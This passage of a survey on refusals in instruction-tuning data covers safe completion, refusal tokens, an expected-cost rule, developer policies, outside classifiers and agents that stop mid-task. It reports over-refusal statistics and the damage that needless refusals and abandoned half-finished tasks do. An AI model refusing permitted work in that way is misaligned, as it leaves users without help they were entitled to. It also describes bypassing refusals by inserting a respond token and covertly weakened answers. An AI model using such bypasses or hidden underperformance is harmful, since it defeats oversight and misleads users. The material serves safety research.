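OpenAI had also changed its policy, from prohibiting advice or instructions for wrongdoing to prohibiting replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm. The reviewers' judgement is especially useful here because they did not see the policy.

A model scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities. Its helpfulness on malicious prompts was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with concrete alternatives scores 3, so much of this gain probably came from more useful refusals. The gain was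 small on benign prompts, where false refusals would appear.

Unsafe replies also became less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Later tests of safe completion

A general answer is not always a safe one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. They sorted the replies to the dual-use prompts by how much help each gave:

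| Reply to the dual-use prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Leaving out the steps therefore did not make the replies safer on average, perhaps because an overview can still reveal a weak point or a mechanism. For the entry about keyless cars, a rewriter would do better to focus on protecting a car than to summarise how thieves work.

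The percentages are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring. On dual-use replies, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, about twice its error across all replies. Uppaal and colleagues also found that when they reworded a dual-use prompt, the models gave safe replies to every version only 53% of the time. GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. When shown a prompt it had previously answered unsafely, it could often identify that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal.

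Flat refusals also remain common in some areas. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of dual-use biology prompts outright and partly complied with 6.8%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and partly complied with 21.3%. OpenAI may want its most capable models to be stricter about biology, so these refusals are not necessarily failures of training. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that models that accept images rarely gave safe completions. The GPT-5 family gave them most often, at an average rate of 7.9%.

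OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. The name is slightly misleading, because any reply passes if it and its actions don't break policy, even a flat refusal. False refusals are reported separately, and according to the card, Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures.

### PsychoSafe and the cost of a template

Some requests should be refused even though the person asking may need help. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, rewrote refusals for such cases using methods from crisis counselling. They collected 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes from public safety datasets, and matched each prompt to one of 14 handwritten replies. In the example they print, the user asks about a method of self-harm. The reply contains a refusal, a statement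 that it was good to reach out, a suggestion for feeling calmer, and crisis lines in the United States and Britain.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 of these pairs, with reasoning added by another model:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, PsychoSafe prompts | 90.6% | 100% |
| Replies that mention outside help | 64.8% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the user's situation (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.37 |
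| Compliance with harmful requests, SORRY-Bench | 17.1% | 0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| MMLU | 84.4% | 80.2% |

The replies became less relevant because the model applied its template too widely. It treated some harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook victims for people planning harm. Each of the 14 replies appears about 500 times on average across the 7,019 prompts, so fine-tuning did little to teach the model to use the details of a request. A long system prompt describing the same approach worked better than fine-tuning, raising the overall quality score from 71.9 to 92.0, compared with 82.7 for the fine-tuned model.

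The two safety tests seem to contradict each other, possibly because they are scored differently. SORRY-Bench measures whether a reply fulfils the request, while XSTest measures whether it refuses, so a supportive message that does neither would count as safe on SORRY-Bench and as compliance on XSTest. If such replies occurred, the fall in false refusals is also doubtful, since a harmless question answered with a crisis message would not count as refused. Barmina and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats XSTest's unsafe prompts as outside its five domains, but SORRY-Bench also covers many kinds of harm outside those domains, and the model complied with none of its requests.

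Kim and Kim's replies, which give only a specific reason, are a simpler form of rewriting that avoids a shared opening.

### Labelling refusals with a marker

Balancing and rewriting set the model's behaviour during training, so a developer who later wants a different refusal rate has to train again. *Refusal Tokens* avoids this by adding special tokens to the model's vocabulary. Before training, the developer puts a "refuse" token in front of every target reply that refuses and a "respond" token in front of every other reply. The model learns to produce one of these tokens first and then a reply that matches it.

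When the model is in use, the probability it gives to the refuse marker serves as a score for the request. The developer chooses a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, and the system inserts the refuse marker when

$$p_\theta(\text{refuse}\mid x) > T$$

The model refuses any request for which the refusal marker's probability is above *T*. Raising *T* from 0.1 to 0.9 limits refusals to requests where that probability is above 90%, without changing the model's weights.

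The developer can also use a separate marker for each category of refusal. In a test with CoCoNot's five categories, lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of them raised refusals of questions without a definite answer from 86% to 94%, and refusals of requests that treat the model as a person from 85% to 90%. Refusals of look-alikes hardly changed, at about 12%. Applying the same threshold to a single general marker raised refusals of look-alikes from 13% to 23%.

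The categories overlap. When the researchers blocked the marker for requests that treat the model as a person, the model often refused under another category. For example, the model might refuse a request for stock tips because it lacks current prices or because financial advice is risky.

On XSTest, the researchers also forced the model to use only the respond marker. The table counts full refusals:

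| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| One refuse marker, normal use | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| One refuse marker, blocked | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Category markers, normal use | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category markers, blocked | 6.8% | 72.5% |

Blocking the single marker cut false refusals by 11 points but justified refusals by 27. The model's separation score, the measure used earlier, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Adjusting a threshold only moves the cut-off between refusing and answering.

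The model still refused many unsafe prompts when the refusal marker was blocked, because it can refuse after a respond marker. In the main CoCoNot test, it did so in 46 of 323 replies that began with a respond marker. Labelling errors could make this more common. If a detector misses a refusal in the training data, the developer gives it a respond marker, and training teaches the model to refuse after that marker.

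The method could also let a user bypass some refusals by inserting the respond marker. A company that controls access to its model can filter the marker out, but it can't do so once it has released the weights.

OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra with a related control that lets the company make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The system card doesn't say how this works.

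### What each method needs and costs

The methods need different materials, and their effects on harmful compliance come from different models and tests:

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Effect on harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Harmless look-alikes with good answers | Generating and checking new prompts | Little change with CoCoNot's contrast examples; a large fall in reasoning models trained on FalseReject |
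| Rewriting | A policy, a capable writer model and a judge | A new reply for each refusal, plus reinforcement learning in OpenAI's version | Unsafe replies fell from 13% to 10% in OpenAI's controlled test; PsychoSafe's results conflict |
| Labelling | A correct label for every reply | Classifying the whole dataset | Little change in normal use; a rise from 9.5% to 36.5% on XSTest with the single marker blocked |

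For a dataset of 100,000 entries with 2,000 refusals, rewriting would require producing and checking 2,000 new replies. Labelling would require 100,000 labels, though a detector that takes little compute could supply most of them. Balancing would require about 200 harmless look-alikes at CoCoNot's ratio of about one for every ten refusals, or 2,000 at one for each refusal.

Only rewriting corrects a bad refusal that is already in the data. If the dataset contains a refusal to write a poem about gunpowder, balancing adds new answers but leaves the refusal in place, where it contradicts them, and labelling only marks it as a refusal for the model.

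Labelling refusals looks more useful as an addition to balancing than as a substitute for it. In *Refusal Tokens*, adding a marker to CoCoNot's refusals without contrast examples barely changed how often Llama 3 8B refused harmless look-alike requests (32.9%, up from 31.8%). When the data included contrast examples, the marker lowered the rate from 18.2% to 13.3%. The same combination helped Llama 3.1 but slightly raised false refusals in a Mistral model, from 12.1% to 14.5%.

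## Choosing which refusals to keep

After finding the refusals in a dataset, a developer can keep each one, replace it with a full or partial answer, or delete the whole entry. This decision is mostly a matter of fact for cannot refusals, but should-not refusals require the developer to judge harm, usually from the text of the request alone. For example, a question about opening a car without its key could come from a thief or from someone who has locked the key inside.

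### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that answering a request leads to harm, *C*_r the cost of a false refusal and *C*_h the cost of harmful compliance. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*_r on average, and answering costs *pC*_h. Refusal is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

The threshold depends only on how much worse harm is than a false refusal. If harm is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them would use the answer to do harm. Refusing everyone is slightly better, because it produces 980 false refusals, while the 20 harms from answering everyone are as bad as 20 × 50 = 1,000 false refusals. With 19 such people, answering is better. The rule for when a model should say "I don't know" has the same form, with a wrong answer in place of the harm.

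The rule is hard to apply to single entries. An LLM judge that sorts 90% of requests correctly can't distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance, and those fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Estimating the harm of keeping or removing refusals once for a whole type of request, such as questions about drug doses, and treating every entry of that type alike is more practical. A training example also affects how the model responds to other requests, so the harm of keeping a refusal includes the false refusals it causes elsewhere.

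### What goes into the costs

The formula does not determine *C*_r and *C*_h, and people disagree about both. Someone who considers explicit fiction harmless would set *C*_h to zero for it and never refuse, while someone who considers it degrading would refuse often. More data about users would not settle this disagreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not train its models to judge instructions by their own view of what is good for society. This keeps the model from making the value judgement, but the people who write its policy and choose its training data still have to make it.

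The two errors also harm different people. A false refusal harms the user, while harmful compliance often harms someone outside the conversation. Either can harm the developer, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A developer that gets bad press for dangerous answers but hears little about needless refusals has a reason to set *C*_r too low. Nurses and security engineers probably face more than their share of needless refusals because they ask alarming questions as part of their work.

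Some of the harm would happen without the model. If the information is in any library, a refusal inconveniences honest users and barely delays the others. The rule can allow for this by counting only the harm that the reply adds:

| Cost of harm, relative to a false refusal | Threshold | Threshold if the reply adds a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 50% |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 16.7% |
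| 500 times | 0.2% | 2.0% |

If causing harm is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, a model should refuse a request with a 5% chance of harm when the information is hard to find elsewhere, and answer when it is easy to find. Availability is a matter of degree, though. Even when a web page covers the subject, a model can add some harm by collecting scattered facts, correcting mistakes and answering follow-up questions.

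### Whether refusals belong in instruction data

Some developers, including Hartford, want instruction data without any refusals so that each team can add its own safety policy separately. This approach also removes false statements about tools and dates. Its weakness is that a model lacks the safety training until someone adds it, and may be released without it.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, deletion reduced false refusals by 1.2 percentage points but increased harmful compliance by 38.3 points. If complying with a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, deletion alone is worthwhile only when the model receives at least about 1,600 harmless look-alikes for every harmful request. If deletion instead reduced false refusals by 30 points, with the same loss of safety, 64 look-alikes would be enough. The case for deletion is therefore much stronger when a dataset contains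 many bad refusals, and stronger still when safety training follows.

Others want refusals in the data because anybody can run an open model without a filter or a monitoring team. The caution the developer trained into the weights is then the only safeguard that comes with the model. People can easily remove it, as the "uncensored" Llama 3 8B shows, so trained refusals offer little protection against anyone willing to modify a model. They still affect everyone who uses the model as released, including people who ask for something dangerous on impulse.

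A third group, which includes Yuan and colleagues with their safe-completion training, prefers partial help as the default. The expected-cost rule can include this option. Suppose a partial answer costs an honest user a share *a* of what a refusal costs, and causes a share *b* of the harm of a full answer. It is the best of the three choices when

$$\frac{aC_r}{aC_r + (1-b)C_h} < p < \frac{(1-a)C_r}{(1-a)C_r + bC_h}$$

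If harm is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, then partial help is best when the chance of harm is between 0.7% and 12%. This range covers many of the requests that a flat rule handles badly.

But it depends on *b* being small. Based on the rates of unsafe replies that Uppaal and colleagues found, *b* is about 0.37 for a concrete answer to a safer version of the request, which shrinks the range to between 0.9% and 3.7%. For a high-level answer to the original request, *b* is above 1, so such an answer is never the best choice. Partial help therefore seems a good default only when the writer can find a safer task that still serves the user.

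### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is harm minimization, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

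Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version kept the old one's absolute prohibitions and much the same order of authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, those of the developer who builds an application, those of the user, and finally defaults that context can override. Under the 2025 version, the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require refusal or safe completion. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

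Suppose a tutoring company allows its model to give only hints. The model is then right to refuse to solve a pupil's equation. But if a dataset stores that refusal without the company's instruction, a model trained on it learns to refuse homework questions from everyone. The dataset's developer should restore the instruction or drop the entry.

The new Spec also covers cases where a user appears to be making a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the model should warn the user or offer a safer alternative, but not override the user's judgement. It also should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, they are also of limited use to someone sorting flagged entries, who needs guidance on the ones near the threshold.

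Anthropic relies more on character than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, and aims to give Claude good values, knowledge and wisdom instead. It also allows Anthropic to provide narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. Because a document of this kind doesn't list which requests to refuse, a developer turning it into SFT data would need people or a capable model to work out what good judgement implies for each request.

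Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft means it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, adds that the principles ban certain actions outright and that the company wants feedback on them. THE Journal reported the same month that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

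Teaching a model to follow that rule would take examples in which an agent stops and reports that it has failed. Because these replies resemble refusals, a detector with a broad definition would flag them. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would remove the examples that teach the model not to cheat.

### Safeguards outside the model

A company that runs its own model can also check requests before they reach it. Anthropic did this on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic did so because Fable 5 without safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, a model that the company had withheld from the public in April.

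Small classifiers screen every request to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, they block offensive cybersecurity techniques, biology topics such as lab methods, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. For biology and cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and later analyses patterns of misuse, since no one layer is enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar mix of alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

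In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 requests on a sensitive topic are harmful. That is 4%, above the 2% threshold, so without a filter the model should refuse them all. If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones, 2 harmful and 912 harmless requests reach the model. Only about 0.2% of these are harmful, so the model should answer them, and refusals on that topic in its SFT data would mostly hurt honest users.

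The weaker model receives the other 86 requests, of which 38 are harmful. Its training data therefore has to include the refusals that the stronger model no longer needs, although its answers may also do less damage. The calculation holds only while the classifier is in place, which a developer who releases the weights can't count on. The two harmful requests that get past the classifier will also be atypical, because people who want to fool it will make their requests look innocent, which probably makes them hard for the stronger model to recognise too.

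Filters also produce false refusals. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. Sending a request to a weaker model harms an honest user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold for doing so. Correcting a classifier is also easier than retraining a large model. Anthropic later rewrote the guidelines for its biology classifier and retrained it on new data made from them. The classifier now triggers on many fewer benign requests, but it still sends dual-use research to the weaker model.

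One launch safeguard, unlike the others, would weaken Fable 5's responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Fortune (2026) describes a backlash over the paragraph that disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. By contrast, Anthropic's support page for Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 describes checks that should visibly switch users to another model.

If a teacher model's answers were deliberately weakened without notice, anyone collecting them for training would have a serious problem. A detector can find "I can't help with that", but a deliberately poor answer looks like an ordinary one and would enter the dataset as a good example. A switch between models can also be hard to notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them, so a dataset whose records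 name one teacher may contain the refusal habits of two models.

### A question about a painkiller

Suppose a detector flags an entry in which the user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the target reply is "I can't give medical advice." The possible harm is an overdose. If 5 in 1,000 people who ask are thinking of harming themselves, and a death is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, then the chance of harm is 0.5% and the threshold is 0.1%, so the rule is to keep the refusal.

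But the daily limit is printed on the packet. If the reply adds only 2% of the harm, the harm counts as 20 times as bad as a false refusal instead of 1,000 times, and the threshold rises to 4.8%, so the model should answer. Refusing is also worse than it looked, because someone who gets no answer may guess and take too much. OpenAI's 2025 principles for ChatGPT include easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and the daily limit is a clear example of such information.

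A wrong number in the new reply could also injure someone. OpenAI classes incorrect medication doses as errors of execution and self-harm instructions as harmful instructions, and it addresses the two separately. For the dataset, that means checking the number against an official source, since a refusal would only hide the problem.

The camps could all agree to replace this refusal with an answer, but they would disagree about a neighbouring entry in which the user asks how much paracetamol would be fatal. A developer who wants instruction data without refusals would remove the entry and leave the subject to a later stage. One who expects people to run the model without safeguards would keep the refusal, preferably paired with the similar but harmless question about the daily limit. A supporter of partial help would withhold the amount, explain that an overdose needs urgent treatment even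 if the person feels well, and say where to find help.

The partial reply seems best for a general chatbot. It withholds little that an honest user needs, while a flat refusal would leave the person most at risk without help. In an application for hospital pharmacists, harm is much less likely and users need the figure, so a full answer may be right. The same dataset can include both entries if each contains the operator's instructions. An outside filter of the kind Anthropic built for Fable 5 would not resolve this case, because its listed areas don't include medication doses.

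### Refusing in the middle of a task

An agent that refuses halfway through a task can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records to a new system might refuse to continue because one file contains passwords, leaving some customers in the old system and some in the new one.

A false refusal therefore does more damage the later it comes in a task. Suppose the finished task is worth 10 units to the user and takes 6 units of time and computing. Refusing at the start loses a net 4 units. Refusing when nine tenths of the work is done loses 10 and saves only 0.6, and cleaning up the half-finished changes might take another 3, for a net loss of 12.4. If the harm would be a loss of 200 units, the probability of harm above which refusing is better rises from 2% at the start to 5.8% near the end.

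On its own, that would reward people who put the harmful step last. An agent should also revise its estimate of harm when a dangerous step turns up late in a task that looked innocent. Refusing early is better still, so the training data should include cases in which the agent reads the whole plan and objects before it changes anything.

Long tasks also give a filter or an overcautious model many chances to make a mistake. If each step has a probability *f* of a false refusal, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

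$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If *f* is 0.5%, a 100-step task has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once. Real errors would cluster, so a security audit might stop nearly every time while most other work was unaffected. A false-refusal rate that looks negligible on single questions can still be too high for agents.

The launch of Fable 5 offers some evidence that this happens in technical work. Anthropic warned that benign technical tasks would sometimes trigger its checks, and advised developers to set up the switch to Opus 4.8 in their own software. A false alarm then lowers the quality of part of the agent's work, whereas without the switch the blocked step would presumably get no answer and the task might end there. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, because in every case it refused some prompts or passed them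 to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The harm a refusal does also depends on how the agent refuses. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and attempt the rest, refusing altogether only if there is no way to proceed. In the customer records example, a good target response would have the agent skip the file with the passwords, finish moving the others, and list what it moved and what it left. Training on a bare "I can't help with that" at the same point would teach the agent to leave the database half-moved.
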